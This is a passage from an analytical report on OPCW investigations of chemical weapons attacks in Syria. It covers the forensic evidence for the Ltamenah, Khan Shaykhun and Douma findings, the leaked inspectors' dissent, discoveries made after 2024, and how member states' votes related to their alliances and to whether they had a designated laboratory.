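Some of the evidence came from bomb fragments, which munitions specialists compared with drawings of Syrian weapons. They judged that the fragments probably came from the M4000, an aerial bomb that Syria had built for chemical agents. The fragments from 30 March included two filling plugs that were still closed. Specialists opened them with considerable difficulty and found traces of sarin's chemical profile inside, where planting them would have been extremely hard.

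The team also considered theft. Syria's government had repeatedly said that its stock was always under its full control and that it had destroyed or used all its M4000 bombs by November 2013. The team found nothing to suggest that Syria had lost any. Syria's assurances thus weakened the case for theft, the best alternative explanation, although a government that had lost chemical weapons would have had good reason to hide it.

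The team also considered whether an armed group had staged the attack with contaminated fragments collected from an old Syrian test range. OPCW's account of the range is not entirely consistent, since it first states that Syria tested some aerial bombs there with sarin and later that none of the aerial munitions tested there contained it. But the team had learned that Syria tested the M4000 with mustard gas, not sarin. A group staging an attack would also have had to time it for when a Syrian jet was overhead, and would presumably have publicised it, yet the 24 March attack received almost no attention.

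To identify the aircraft, the team combined witness accounts with flight data and reports from spotters, who warned people in opposition areas of approaching aircraft. One source reported that on 30 March a Su-22 left Shayrat airbase at 5:36 and returned at 6:03. The base is about 95 km from Ltamenah, or nearly six minutes away at 1,000 km/h, so the bomb must have fallen by about 5:57. This fits the witnesses' estimate of "approximately 6:00", and anyone can check the calculation with a map.

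The type of aircraft mattered because Russian jets were also flying in the area. Only the Syrian air force used the Su-22 there, and Russia had retired its own version by 1998. Both Su-22 squadrons at Shayrat belonged to the 50th Brigade of the 22nd Air Division, so the team could name the unit. The team believed that such attacks required approval at the highest level, but could not trace the chain of command with enough certainty to establish who gave the order.

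#### The chlorine attack

The evidence for the hospital attack was different. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, and the traces it leaves can have other sources. The samples contained more chloride near the cylinders than farther away, which suggests that the cylinders had released chlorine, but the team acknowledged that the chemistry did not conclusively show where it came from. A medical expert who reviewed 33 patients' records could not conclude with high confidence from the symptoms alone that chlorine had caused them.

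The OPCW never obtained the cylinder, so a forensic institute estimated from images that it was about 38 cm wide and that the hole in the roof was about 60 cm wide. Witnesses described a helicopter, and spotters had reported two leaving the government's airbase at Hama 15 to 20 minutes before the attack. The armed groups had no aircraft in the area. This is good evidence that a government helicopter dropped the cylinder, but a designated laboratory could do very little to check it.

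#### What a laboratory could check

| Step in the sarin findings | What it rests on | Could a designated laboratory check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin was on the fragments and in the soil | Analysis by designated laboratories | Yes, with a sample |
| Its profile matches Syria's stock | Laboratory analysis and experiments | Yes, with samples from both the site and the stock |
| Nobody else made sarin this way | Information available to the Secretariat | Only partly |
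| The fragments came from the craters | Videos, interviews and custody records | No |
| They were parts of M4000 bombs | Munitions specialists and drawings of Syrian weapons | No, but other munitions specialists could |
| A Su-22 from Shayrat dropped them | Flight data, spotters and witnesses | No |
| The aircraft belonged to the 50th Brigade | Information on where Syrian units were based | No |
| Theft and staging were implausible | The Secretariat's judgement of all the evidence | No |

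Information from other governments matters most in the lower half of the table. For example, member states told the team that former members of Syria's chemical weapons unit were at Shayrat in late March 2017. The public report does not name those states, so readers cannot tell whether they were Syria's enemies or how they knew. The sarin findings would still be fairly strong without this claim, because the bomb parts, the chemistry and the flights all point to the Syrian air force.

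### The team's reports so far

The team has published five reports on seven incidents. It issued none in 2025, and the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's incomplete catalogue lists no sixth report among the OPCW documents from mid-September to early November 2026.

| Report | Place and date of attack | Chemical | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 8 April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force, 50th Brigade |
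| First, 8 April 2020 | Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| Second, 12 April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| Third, 27 January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| Fourth, 22 February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Mustard gas | Islamic State |
| Fifth, 21 January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

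The finding against Islamic State shows that the team does not automatically blame the Syrian government. But it is weak evidence of impartiality, because no member state defended Islamic State and the joint body had already blamed the group for a mustard gas attack that hit the same town eleven days earlier.

Four of the seven incidents involved chlorine, so the sarin comparison is not typical of the team's work. Laboratories can contribute more to a chlorine case if the OPCW has the cylinder. It had the one from Kafr Zeita, so they could examine the corrosion, paint and brass valve for signs of chlorine. These tests can help show that the cylinder released chlorine, but not whose helicopter carried it. Markings on a cylinder are also uncertain evidence of ownership. In March 2026, OPCW (2026) added a note to the Kafr Zeita report's table of markings, pointing out that such cylinders are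 meant for multiple uses.

Three of the nine incidents on the team's original list, all from April 2014, still have no published finding, though the evidence for them may now improve. Syria's new government cooperated with the Kafr Zeita investigation, the first time Syria had cooperated with the team. It later gave the OPCW around 100,000 documents on the old chemical weapons programme, according to the Syrian state news agency report *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). If these include orders or flight logs, they could help establish who ordered the attacks, a question the team could not answer about Ltamenah. Checking them would require people who can authenticate Syrian military records, a skill that the OPCW's proficiency tests do not cover.

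## The disputes over the Syria findings

Russia and the Assad government mostly disputed the OPCW's Syria findings by questioning where samples came from, how gas cylinders had reached the buildings where inspectors found them, and whether the Secretariat was neutral. Governments that rejected the findings seldom argued that the OPCW's laboratories had identified the wrong chemical. Better access to Syria, unlike better laboratories, might have settled the main disputes. Inspectors have had much more access since the Assad government fell in December 2024.

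### Custody at Khan Shaykhun

The sarin attack of 4 April 2017 killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, a town held by armed opposition groups. The Fact-Finding Mission considered the town too dangerous to visit, so it worked from Türkiye, where hospitals were treating some of the victims. Its members attended three autopsies and obtained samples from the dead and from survivors. Soil and other material from the town came from people who had collected it with no inspector present.

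Russia objected that this broke the chain of custody. Nobody from the OPCW could confirm that a given soil sample came from the crater. The Mission tried to compensate with interviews, photographs and videos, but their reliability depends on the people who supplied them. The lack of confirmation matters more for some samples than for others.

| Material | What analysis can establish | What it leaves open |
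|---|---|---|
| Blood and tissue from victims in Türkiye | These people had absorbed sarin or something very like it | Where they absorbed it, and who released it |
| Soil and objects from people in the town | The material contains sarin with a particular chemical profile | Whether it came from the crater |
| Samples from the Syrian government | The other side's material contains sarin too | Whether a bomb or a device on the ground released it |

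The government's samples are especially useful because they contained sarin, as did those from its enemies in the civil war. Both sides would have had to plant it to fake these results, so it is hard to doubt that there was sarin in the town. Syria and Russia argued instead that someone had set off a sarin device on the ground to frame the air force. The samples cannot rule that out, but the sarin's impurities resembled those in sarin from Ltamenah, so anyone staging the attack would have needed sarin like Syria's.

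The joint UN-OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government in October 2017, but they also noted that, according to hospital records, 57 patients had arrived before the attack, some of them at hospitals far from the town. The investigators did not pursue this and could not tell whether it indicated staging or poor record-keeping amid the chaos. Russia had good reason to complain about that, but false admission times would not explain how sarin got into the bodies of people whose autopsies inspectors attended. The gap in custody does little to weaken the finding that people died of sarin, but it does more to weaken the inferences linking the sarin to the crater and the crater to an aircraft.

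### The Mission's report on Douma

Inspectors did reach the site in Douma, a city just outside Damascus. According to OPCW (2020), Syria itself asked for the mission and Russia promised to help. Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW team visits Douma, Syria* (2018) reported that the inspectors collected their first samples on 21 April 2018. But the attack had taken place on 7 April, and by the time the inspectors arrived, the main suspect, the Syrian government, controlled the city.

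The United States, Britain and France had also bombed Syrian government targets in response, a week before the inspectors took their first sample. A finding that there had been no chemical attack would have embarrassed all three, so they had a motive to influence the result, while Syria and Russia had a motive to discredit it.

An interim report followed in July 2018. By then, laboratories had tested about a quarter of the 129 samples and found possible signs of chlorine but no nerve agent, according to Al-Bab's *OPCW finds possible use of chlorine, no evidence of sarin, in Douma* (2018), an article on a website about Middle Eastern politics. The team had also visited two places where the Syrian authorities suspected rebels of making chemical weapons, and found no indication of this.

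In its final report, published on 1 March 2019, the Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine as a weapon. It said the chemical was "likely" to be molecular chlorine (chlorine gas) and that it was "possible" the gas came from two yellow industrial cylinders at the scene.

The Mission had no mandate to say who was responsible, but it came close to doing so when it gave its view of how the cylinders got there. Only the government and its Russian ally were flying over Douma, so cylinders dropped from the air must have come from the government's side. If someone placed them by hand, the attack was probably staged to incriminate the government.

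### Whether the chemical was chlorine

Chlorine gas soon disperses, so chemists look for compounds it forms with wood, fabric and other materials. Household bleach can form some of the same compounds, so the chemists have to judge which compounds are present together and in what amounts.

In November 2019 WikiLeaks published an email that a member of the Mission had sent to a senior official in June 2018. The sender, who had helped to write the interim report, complained that the redrafted version overstated the evidence. He argued that it singled out chlorine although other chemicals were possible, and that it described levels as high when some were only one or two parts per billion.

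The interim report that the OPCW published two weeks later was more cautious than the draft. It listed chlorinated compounds found in the samples and said that work on their significance was continuing. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) apparently refers to the writer of the complaint as Inspector B. It says he raised concerns about the draft and then confirmed in writing that he agreed with the published text. His complaint about the interim report therefore seems to have succeeded.

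Other leaked documents concerned the victims. In June 2018 the team consulted toxicologists, who doubted that chlorine explained what they saw in the images. Many of the dead lay close together indoors, although chlorine's smell and sting normally drive people towards fresh air. In its final report, the Mission conceded that it could not link the symptoms to a particular chemical without autopsies or samples from the dead.

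The Investigation and Identification Team returned to these questions in its report on Douma, OPCW (2023). The team used data on 70 samples and consulted a third designated laboratory in addition to the Mission's two. It also consulted an outside chemist and a toxicologist new to the case, and used two separate models of how the gas spread.

The team concluded that one cylinder hit the top of a three-storey building, burst, and quickly released chlorine at very high concentrations, killing 43 people whom the team could name. Unlike a slow leak, a sudden rush of gas through the building would help explain why people did not get out. The team also used the chemical data to test whether someone had staged the scene, for example with bleach.

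The OPCW answered the objections about chemistry with evidence, although much of it came almost five years after the attack. The medical evidence remains weaker because nobody examined the bodies for the OPCW. A government with one good chemist could assess most of the chemical argument from the published report, but would need a toxicologist for the rest.

### How the cylinders arrived

In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics critical of Western policy on Syria, published an engineering assessment by an OPCW inspector. The assessment was dated 27 February 2019, two days before the Mission's final report. The inspector judged it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them.

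One cylinder lay over a hole in a rooftop floor but had not gone through it. The other had broken through the roof of a second building into the apartment below. Engineers can test explanations of such scenes because the energy of a falling object depends on the height of its fall. Without air resistance, an object that falls from height h lands at a speed of √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A cylinder dropped from a helicopter at 500 metres would land at about 99 metres per second, and one dropped 10 metres from a neighbouring roof would land at about 14. The first would have 50 times as much energy. These heights are illustrative, and air resistance would reduce the difference somewhat.

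This calculation can help rule out the possibility that someone pushed the cylinder off the building next door. It is less useful for testing whether a shell made the hole and someone later laid the cylinder beside it. For that, engineers have to compare the dents and scratches on the cylinder with the broken concrete and steel around it.

The OPCW's first reply relied on both evidence and procedure. In late 2018 the Mission had consulted three outside experts, in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy, who used computer models. Director-General Arias explained in May 2019 that the inspector's assessment belonged with the new team because it pointed towards attribution, which was outside the Mission's mandate. That was a weak reason to set the assessment aside, since the Mission's own experts had been studying how the same cylinders ended up where they were.

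OPCW replied more fully in the 2023 report, which devotes almost 30 pages to impact and delivery. According to OPCW, specialists simulated almost 80,000 trajectories, and two outside institutions ran separate drop trials with cylinders. Three munitions specialists gave their opinions, one working independently of the other two.

The simulations provide less support than their number suggests, because runs of the same model share the same assumptions. The drop trials are probably better evidence, since they used real cylinders and their results did not depend on a model's physics being correct.

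The team also took the rival explanations from Syria and Russia seriously enough to list them in detail. They included:

- faked videos of medical staff treating people who pretended to be ill;
- bodies of people whom armed groups had killed elsewhere;
- cylinders that someone placed by hand at holes from earlier shelling, or at newly dug ones;
- cylinders that someone dropped from adjacent buildings or launched from the ground;
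- bleach or pesticides that someone spread to imitate a chlorine attack.

The team obtained no concrete information to support any of these. It concluded that at least one Syrian Mi-8/17 helicopter, under the control of an elite unit called the Tiger Forces, had taken off from Dumayr airbase and dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40.

Nobody can now repeat the most direct check, because the cylinders no longer exist. In 2018 Syria told the Secretariat that it was keeping them in a secure place for its own investigation. In July 2021 it reported that an Israeli air strike had destroyed them, and it never shared the results of its investigation. If Syria believed that its enemies had planted the cylinders, it had good reason to let independent engineers examine them. It also refused the team access to the two buildings.

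Russia also objected on procedural grounds. In January 2022, the Secretariat asked Russia for information about who might have carried out the attack. Russia replied that the 2018 decision was unlawful and that it therefore had no duty to cooperate, and it gave no further evidence.

The published evidence favours the view that a helicopter dropped the cylinders. The leaked assessment drew partly on a report by university professors that covered only one of the two cylinders, whereas the team's work covered both and included physical trials. The team also worked after critics had pointed out possible weak points, which usually makes for a better investigation. A state without engineers cannot rerun the models, so it still has to trust the Secretariat's choice of specialists.

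### How the Secretariat handled dissent

The OPCW's inquiry into the leak interviewed 29 people and issued its report in February 2020. It concluded that two former officials, Inspectors A and B, had deliberately breached confidentiality, but found too little evidence to establish who gave the engineering assessment to the website. Both men refused to cooperate, though Inspector B was willing to review the draft report on conditions the OPCW would not accept.

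Inspector A wrote the assessment. According to the OPCW, he contacted companies about an engineering study in July 2018 without permission, and the Mission's leader told him to stop. He then recruited the professors, misled them into thinking that the OPCW had officially engaged them, and gave them a USB drive containing highly confidential files. He later got written authorisation from a senior official who did not know he had been told to stop. If this account is right, he plainly broke the rules.

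The inquiry also gave some reasons to doubt Inspector A's conclusions. He was not a member of the Mission and had not seen its witness interviews, its laboratory results or the work of its three outside experts. Inspector B left the OPCW in August 2018, before the Mission did most of its analysis. These facts matter, but they do not refute the engineering argument, because an engineer can compare a dent with a hole without reading witness statements. Inspector A had also helped take measurements at one location and process the cylinders.

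*OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020), an article on the site Antiwar.com, correctly objected that the inquiry did not address the substance of the inspectors' claims. The inquiry identified no error in Inspector A's calculations and did not explain why the Mission leader refused to allow the inspector's outside study. Its task was to investigate breaches of confidentiality, which could not show whether the Douma findings were sound, but the OPCW also used it to defend those findings.

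The inquiry's independence was also limited. A news report, *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds*, repeated the OPCW's description of the investigators as independent and from outside the organisation. But Melono (2020), in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, told member states that she had led the inquiry with help from two outside investigators. The OPCW's second most senior official was therefore in charge of investigating people who had criticised the organisation.

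The two inspectors' objections were worth hearing because both had been team leaders and had long experience at the OPCW, about 11 years in total for Inspector A and about 16 for Inspector B. That does not make them right, and they do not seem to have spoken for the staff as a whole. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) concluded that the leaks cast doubt on claims that managers had systematically ignored staff views, though they confirmed a dispute with one employee, whom the OPCW suspended and escorted from the building.

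Russia took the dispute to the United Nations and held an informal meeting of Security Council members on 20 January 2020. At the meeting, Ian Henderson, one of the inspectors, suggested that there might not have been a chemical attack. Russia then circulated a summary of the meeting and a letter from the Courage Foundation, which supports whistleblowers, as UN documents under a covering letter (Nebenzia, 2020, *Cartas idénticas de fecha 4 de febrero de 2020*). Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* notes that the investigative site Bellingcat and other independent experts had reviewed the leaks and found that they did not undermine the Mission's conclusions.

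The OPCW responded to dissent almost entirely on procedural grounds. It could have let both inspectors present their case to a panel of outside engineers and chemists under the usual confidentiality rules, and then published the panel's reasons. A government without its own specialists would have found those reasons more useful than a ruling on who had shown a document to whom. The panel might also have settled the argument about the cylinders well before 2023.

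### Money, intelligence and laboratories

Critics also make a broader charge, that the Secretariat depends on Western governments and produces the findings they want.

The Secretariat depends on member states' money. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported on 23 November that the OPCW lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. A single government can therefore disrupt the Secretariat's work by withholding its contribution. But withholding money is a clumsy way to influence a particular finding, and in this case it threatens work that the US government publicly supports.

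Personal pressure would be more effective, and there is a precedent. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove the first Director-General, José Bustani, and an international labour tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful. Consortium News' *New Leaks Shatter OPCW's Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers* (2020) recounts Bustani's claim that the American official John Bolton threatened him and his family. It also alleges that the United States pressed OPCW officials over Douma in mid-2018, when Bolton was national security adviser. The precedent made that allegation worth investigating, but the OPCW's inquiry into the leak did not cover it. Even if the pressure occurred, critics would need to show that it changed the findings.

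The charge about intelligence is harder to assess, because the Secretariat does not publicly name most of the governments that give it information. The governments most willing to help were probably the most hostile to Assad, and Syria and Russia made this imbalance worse by refusing to supply evidence. The team did try to spread its sources. Its staff on the Douma case came from all five regional groups, and it engaged ten outside experts and specialists from three regions. But if those experts all started from the same government's intelligence, their different nationalities would protect less well against error.

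The network's inclusion of laboratories in Russia, China and Iran is weak evidence about who analysed the Syrian samples, though it is the usual reply to complaints about Western laboratories. Laboratories did much of the work on Douma between 2018 and 2020, and none of the proficiency test credits given in those years for analysing real samples went to laboratories in Russia, China or Iran.

A sceptical government could reasonably suspect from the missing credits that those three countries had no part, though their absence does not prove it. The OPCW could weaken this suspicion by sending part of each disputed sample to a laboratory outside the Western group and its allies, and announcing this without naming the laboratory. Chinese and Iranian laboratories have earned credits since then, so the Secretariat may already be moving in this direction.

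The Mission investigated complaints against both sides. Guterres (2018) sent the Security Council the Mission's interim report on Douma and its report on incidents in Al-Hamadaniyah and Karm al-Tarrab, where the Syrian government accused armed groups of using chemicals. The Mission could not determine with confidence whether anyone had used a chemical weapon in either place. To establish a double standard, a critic would have to show that similar evidence led the Mission to different conclusions depending on which side it implicated, not just that the outcomes differed.

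### What inspectors have found since December 2024

Arias visited Damascus in February 2025 and called the trip "a reset" after eleven years of obstruction (Global Issues, *Syria*, 2025). In March and April, inspectors visited a dozen sites in and around the capital, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). The sites included parts of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, which outsiders had long believed was central to the weapons programme.

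| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Inspectors sample decaying barrels buried in the ground; analysis reveals a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product |
| January 2026 | Inspectors take four more samples from the barrels, in which designated laboratories find another agent |
| January and March 2026 | Syria hands over 37 sealed boxes of documents |
| May 2026 | Inspectors find dozens of undeclared chemical munitions |
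| August 2026 | Inspectors verify the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from the May discovery |
| Early November 2026 | Inspectors identify what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons |
| Late November 2026 | Syria announces the destruction of a first chemical missile |

Most of the details up to May come from the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), one of the Director-General's monthly reports. The inspectors found the munitions at several undeclared locations in the northern coastal and central areas. They also found chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Laboratories were still analysing the chemicals when the report appeared.

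Dallafior described the later developments to the member states on 24 November, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). The destruction of the 42 bombs was the first the OPCW had verified in Syria since 2014. *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reported that the missile was also destroyed under OPCW verification. Both articles come from Syria's state news agency, which has an interest in presenting the new government as cooperative. But the London-based newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat also carried Dallafior's statement about the bombs, in *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

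Much of the search remains to be done. Syria declared 26 locations, and the Secretariat has information suggesting that over 100 others may have been involved. By May, inspectors had visited just over 20 locations and collected 19 samples. Security problems forced them to leave Syria on 17 March and suspend work for several weeks. Of the 26 issues the Secretariat had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014, 19 remained open.

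### What the discoveries confirm

The discoveries confirm that Syria's declaration was incomplete. The Secretariat had reported since 2014 that it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete, while the Assad government insisted that it had given up its weapons. The Secretariat's staff inferred from gaps and inconsistencies that Syria was hiding something, and they found it once they were able to look. This is valuable evidence of the Secretariat's reliability for states that cannot check such claims themselves.

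At the Security Council in June, Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame for the new finds and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself", according to Global Issues. The question about blame deserves an answer, because the finds do not show who carried out each attack.

The bombs described in the May report do not show how much sarin Syria kept. The report did not give their model or contents, and under the Convention a bomb designed for chemical warfare is a chemical weapon even if it is empty. If some were M4000 bombs, the type the team linked to the Ltamenah attacks, they would contradict Syria's claim that it had used or destroyed all bombs of that type by November 2013. That would strengthen the Ltamenah findings, but investigators would still need the flight data and fragments to connect a particular bomb to a particular attack.

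Finding hidden weapons may have little effect on a single attribution, as the odds formula from the sarin comparison shows. Suppose inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding hidden bombs if the air force had carried out a certain sarin attack, and a 60% chance if it had not, because a government may hide weapons without using them. The discovery would multiply the odds that the air force was responsible by about 1.6. If the odds had been even, the probability would rise from 50% to 61%. These figures are illustrative, but hidden weapons are evidence that a government was capable of an attack and deceived inspectors, which could both be true even if it did not carry out every attack.

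The munitions matter even less for Douma and the other chlorine attacks, because nobody doubted that the government could obtain chlorine and fly helicopters. Gas cylinders might have been more informative, but 75 undeclared ones disappeared from a location in the Aleppo area that inspectors visited in January 2026. The new Syrian army opened an investigation, and the Secretariat was still waiting for the findings in May. The OPCW has not publicly linked those cylinders to any attack, so it is unclear how much evidence was lost.

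The new government also has its own interests. Many of its leaders fought Assad, and it controls the sites, the documents and access to many of the witnesses. Raed al-Saleh, the minister who hosted Dallafior in Damascus, used to lead the White Helmets, whom Syria and Russia accused of staging the Douma attack. None of this suggests that anyone planted the munitions, and dozens of old bombs and rockets at several locations would be hard to fake. But investigators should authenticate documents from this government as carefully as they would have Assad's.

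Destroying the weapons removes a danger but could also remove evidence. The Executive Council has allowed faster destruction on site in exceptional cases, and the Secretariat has been working with Syria on plans that would preserve evidence of past use. Any later dispute about the 42 bombs that no longer exist will depend on the photographs, measurements and samples that inspectors kept. The engineers who studied Douma after the cylinders had gone faced the same problem.

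The best new evidence about individual attacks will probably come from witnesses and documents. The Secretariat had planned interviews and site visits for the spring of 2026 as part of its investigations of alleged attacks, but it postponed them to June. Syria promised to help it reach witnesses. CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reported in September that Syria was preparing the first court hearing for suspects linked to the programme. If the trials are fair, defence lawyers will be able to challenge the evidence in a way that Assad's government never did because it refused to take part.

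## How states without a laboratory decide what to believe

Member states voted on Syria three times while the Assad government was still obstructing inspectors. Most of the states that voted had no designated laboratory. The roll calls suggest that having one made little difference to whether a government accepted the Secretariat's findings, and that its alliances mattered far more.

### The votes of 2018, 2021 and 2023

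Britain proposed the June 2018 decision that gave the Secretariat its attribution mandate. Russia and China withdrew a rival draft in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi dropped after Britain's passed, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session of the Conference* (2018).

The second vote followed from the first. After the new team blamed the Syrian air force for the Ltamenah attacks, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind those attacks. Syria did not comply, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended the country's rights to vote, stand for election and hold office. The OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before (Arms Control Association, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*).

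On 30 November 2023 the Conference went further and adopted collective measures. OPCW (2023) summarised these as restricting transfers of chemicals to Syria and supporting international investigations.

The table gives the votes for, against and abstaining, in that order. The first two columns come from The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria*, and the third is the roll call from the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Eighth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2023), grouped by region.

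| Regional group | June 2018 | April 2021 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9–7–7 | 11–1–16 | 4–2–21 |
| Asia | 17–12–12 | 16–9–16 | 8–5–20 |
| Eastern Europe | 18–2–0 | 18–3–0 | 18–2–1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 10–3–7 | 14–2–1 | 11–1–3 |
| Western European and other states | 28–0–1 | 28–0–1 | 28–0–0 |
| Total | 82–24–27 | 87–15–34 | 69–10–45 |

The OPCW did not list the abstentions in 2018, and SIPRI counts 26 instead of 27.

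The votes of the Western and Eastern European groups hardly changed in five years. Most Latin American states that voted were in favour in 2021 and 2023. African votes in favour fell from 11 in 2021 to 4 in 2023, with Botswana, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Morocco switching from voting yes to abstaining. No African state co-sponsored the 2023 decision.

The Trench's claim that a majority in every region supported the 2021 decision is true only if abstentions are left out. Among the states that answered the roll call, 11 of 28 African states and 16 of 41 Asian states voted yes.

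Syria's government complained that only 45% of the Convention's members had voted for the suspension, according to Al Bawaba's *Why is Syria Condemning The OPCW?*. That figure is correct, but the Convention requires two-thirds of members present and voting, and the vote of 87 to 15 was well above that.

Still, the abstainers could have changed the result both times. The suspension would have failed in 2021 if 29 of the 34 abstainers had voted no, and just 25 of the 45 abstainers could have defeated the 2023 decision by voting no. A government that abstains in the Conference because it cannot judge the evidence therefore leaves the outcome to the governments that vote.

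Another 57 members did not vote in 2021, and none of them had a designated laboratory. Their not voting is weak evidence that they doubted the Secretariat's findings, because a state has to register for the session, have a delegate in the room during the roll call, and usually owe less than two years' contributions. These conditions can be hard to meet for a small country with no embassy in The Hague.

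### Whether laboratory owners voted differently

If being able to check the chemistry changed governments' minds, states with a designated laboratory should have voted differently from the rest. According to OPCW, 20 states had a laboratory designated for environmental samples in March 2021. The table compares that list with the roll-call vote four weeks later, as recorded in OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021).

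| April 2021 | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 states with a laboratory | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 173 states without one | 72 | 11 | 33 | 57 |

Among states that took a side, 79% of those with a laboratory and 87% of those without one voted to suspend Syria. That gap means very little, because one more yes vote, from Pakistan, would have raised the first figure to 84%.

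The difference in abstentions is larger. Only one of the 20 laboratory owners, India, abstained, compared with 28% of the other participating states. A random selection of 20 of the 136 participants would include at most one abstainer about 1.7% of the time. So laboratory owners were probably more willing to take a side, but the table cannot show that their laboratories were the reason. Owners tend to be rich or heavily armed states with large diplomatic services, and 12 of the 20 belonged to the Western group, in which almost no state abstained.

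Alliances explain much more. All 30 of NATO's members at the time voted yes, including 21 without a laboratory. All six members of Russia's military alliance, the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), voted no, and only Russia had a laboratory. They had set out a common position the day before in the CSTO's *Joint Statement by the Member States of the Collective Security Treaty Organization* (2021). Within each alliance, states with and without a laboratory voted the same way.

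That leaves 100 voters outside both alliances. Of the ten with a laboratory, six voted yes, three voted no and one abstained. Of the 90 without one, 51 voted yes, six voted no and 33 abstained. The yes shares were similar, at 60% and 57%. The states with a laboratory still abstained less often, but with only ten of them, the chance that ten voters drawn at random would include at most one abstention rises to about 8.5%.

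The same 20 states also split 15 in favour, 4 against and 1 abstaining in both 2018 and 2023. The same 15 voted in favour each time. Only India and Pakistan changed, with India moving from voting against in 2018 to abstaining, and Pakistan from abstaining to voting against. None of the 20 changed its vote between 2021 and 2023, whereas 15 of the 94 other states that voted both times did.

The clearest evidence that expertise did not settle the matter comes from China, Iran and Russia. They had designated laboratories throughout and could read the same confidential annexes as Britain and Germany, yet the two groups voted on opposite sides three times.

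It seems much more likely that the experts' advice did not determine the vote than that the governments' experts disagreed about the evidence. They could have disagreed about the flight paths and the gas cylinders, but it is hard to believe that they disagreed about the sarin. This does not mean that NATO members ignored the evidence, since a government can vote with its allies and also be right. The roll call shows only how governments voted, and some may have privately accepted findings that they voted against acting on.

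Brazil comes closest to a before-and-after test of whether having a designated laboratory changes how a state votes. It voted yes in April 2021 without one, gained one within about two years, and abstained in November 2023 for stated reasons unrelated to chemistry.

### The reasons delegations gave

Eighteen delegations explained their votes in April 2021. Governments write such statements for publication and may leave out their real motives, but the statements show which arguments they were prepared to defend.

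Brazil gave the fullest explanation of why it trusted the evidence. In March 2019, before the investigation team began work, Brazil (2019) told the Executive Council that the team's investigations must be impartial, balanced and comprehensive. Two years later its ambassador, França (2021), said in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Paulo Roberto Caminha de Castilhos França* that Brazil had carefully studied the reports of all three investigating bodies and that they contained "ample evidence" of repeated chemical attacks. Brazil formed this view by reading the reports, which any member state could have done. França also called the Secretariat's role in clarifying such incidents "irreplaceable".

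Morocco also voted yes. Its ambassador praised the Secretariat's professionalism and presented the vote as support for the 2018 decision, while deploring the lack of consensus (Bellouki (2021), in *Explication de vote faite par S. E. M. Abdelouahab Bellouki*). He offered no view on the evidence from Ltamenah. The vote reflected trust in the institution, but Morocco abstained on the further measures in 2023.

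Mexico accepted the OPCW's investigations but opposed the penalty against Syria, so its abstention in 2021 should not be counted as doubt about the findings. Torres Córdova (2021), in *Statement by Minister Mauricio Torres Córdova*, backed the OPCW's mechanisms and urged Syria to cooperate with them, but opposed measures that might exclude a party from the negotiating table. Mexico had voted for the attribution mandate in 2018, and it co-sponsored the 2023 measures, which did not further restrict Syria's participation. Of the 34 states that abstained in 2021, only Mexico voted yes in 2023.

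South Africa's position is harder to classify. South Africa (2021) regretted the polarisation of the membership "along geo-political lines" and said that any reported use "founded on conclusive evidence" deserved a response. The investigation team uses a lower standard, reasonable grounds to believe, so a government that insists on conclusive evidence could reject its findings without finding a mistake in them. South Africa did not say whether the Ltamenah report met its standard, though it would have been better able to judge than most states because it has experienced chemists at Protechnik.

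The explanations from states with laboratories are no more technical. India (2021) abstained, saying that investigations should scrupulously follow the Convention's procedures and that it preferred dialogue. Pakistan (2021) voted no, arguing that attribution "is the prerogative of the United Nations Security Council" and complaining of a "tyranny of numbers". Neither mentioned sarin, samples or laboratories. Iran (2021) called the team's mandate illegal. China objected to the decision's content and to forcing it through by a vote, according to the Chinese state television report *Netherlands-Syria/Chemical Weapons* (CCTV+, 2021).

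States without a laboratory made the same legal argument. The State of Palestine (2021) voted no because it considered the OPCW an essentially technical organisation and opposed any mechanism the Convention did not provide for. Later that year, Laos said the team was outside the Convention's mandate and that its abstention on the OPCW's annual report was "meant to reject" the paragraphs about the team (The Trench's *OPCW*). An abstention can therefore mean anything from sympathy with the decision, as in Mexico's case, to rejection.

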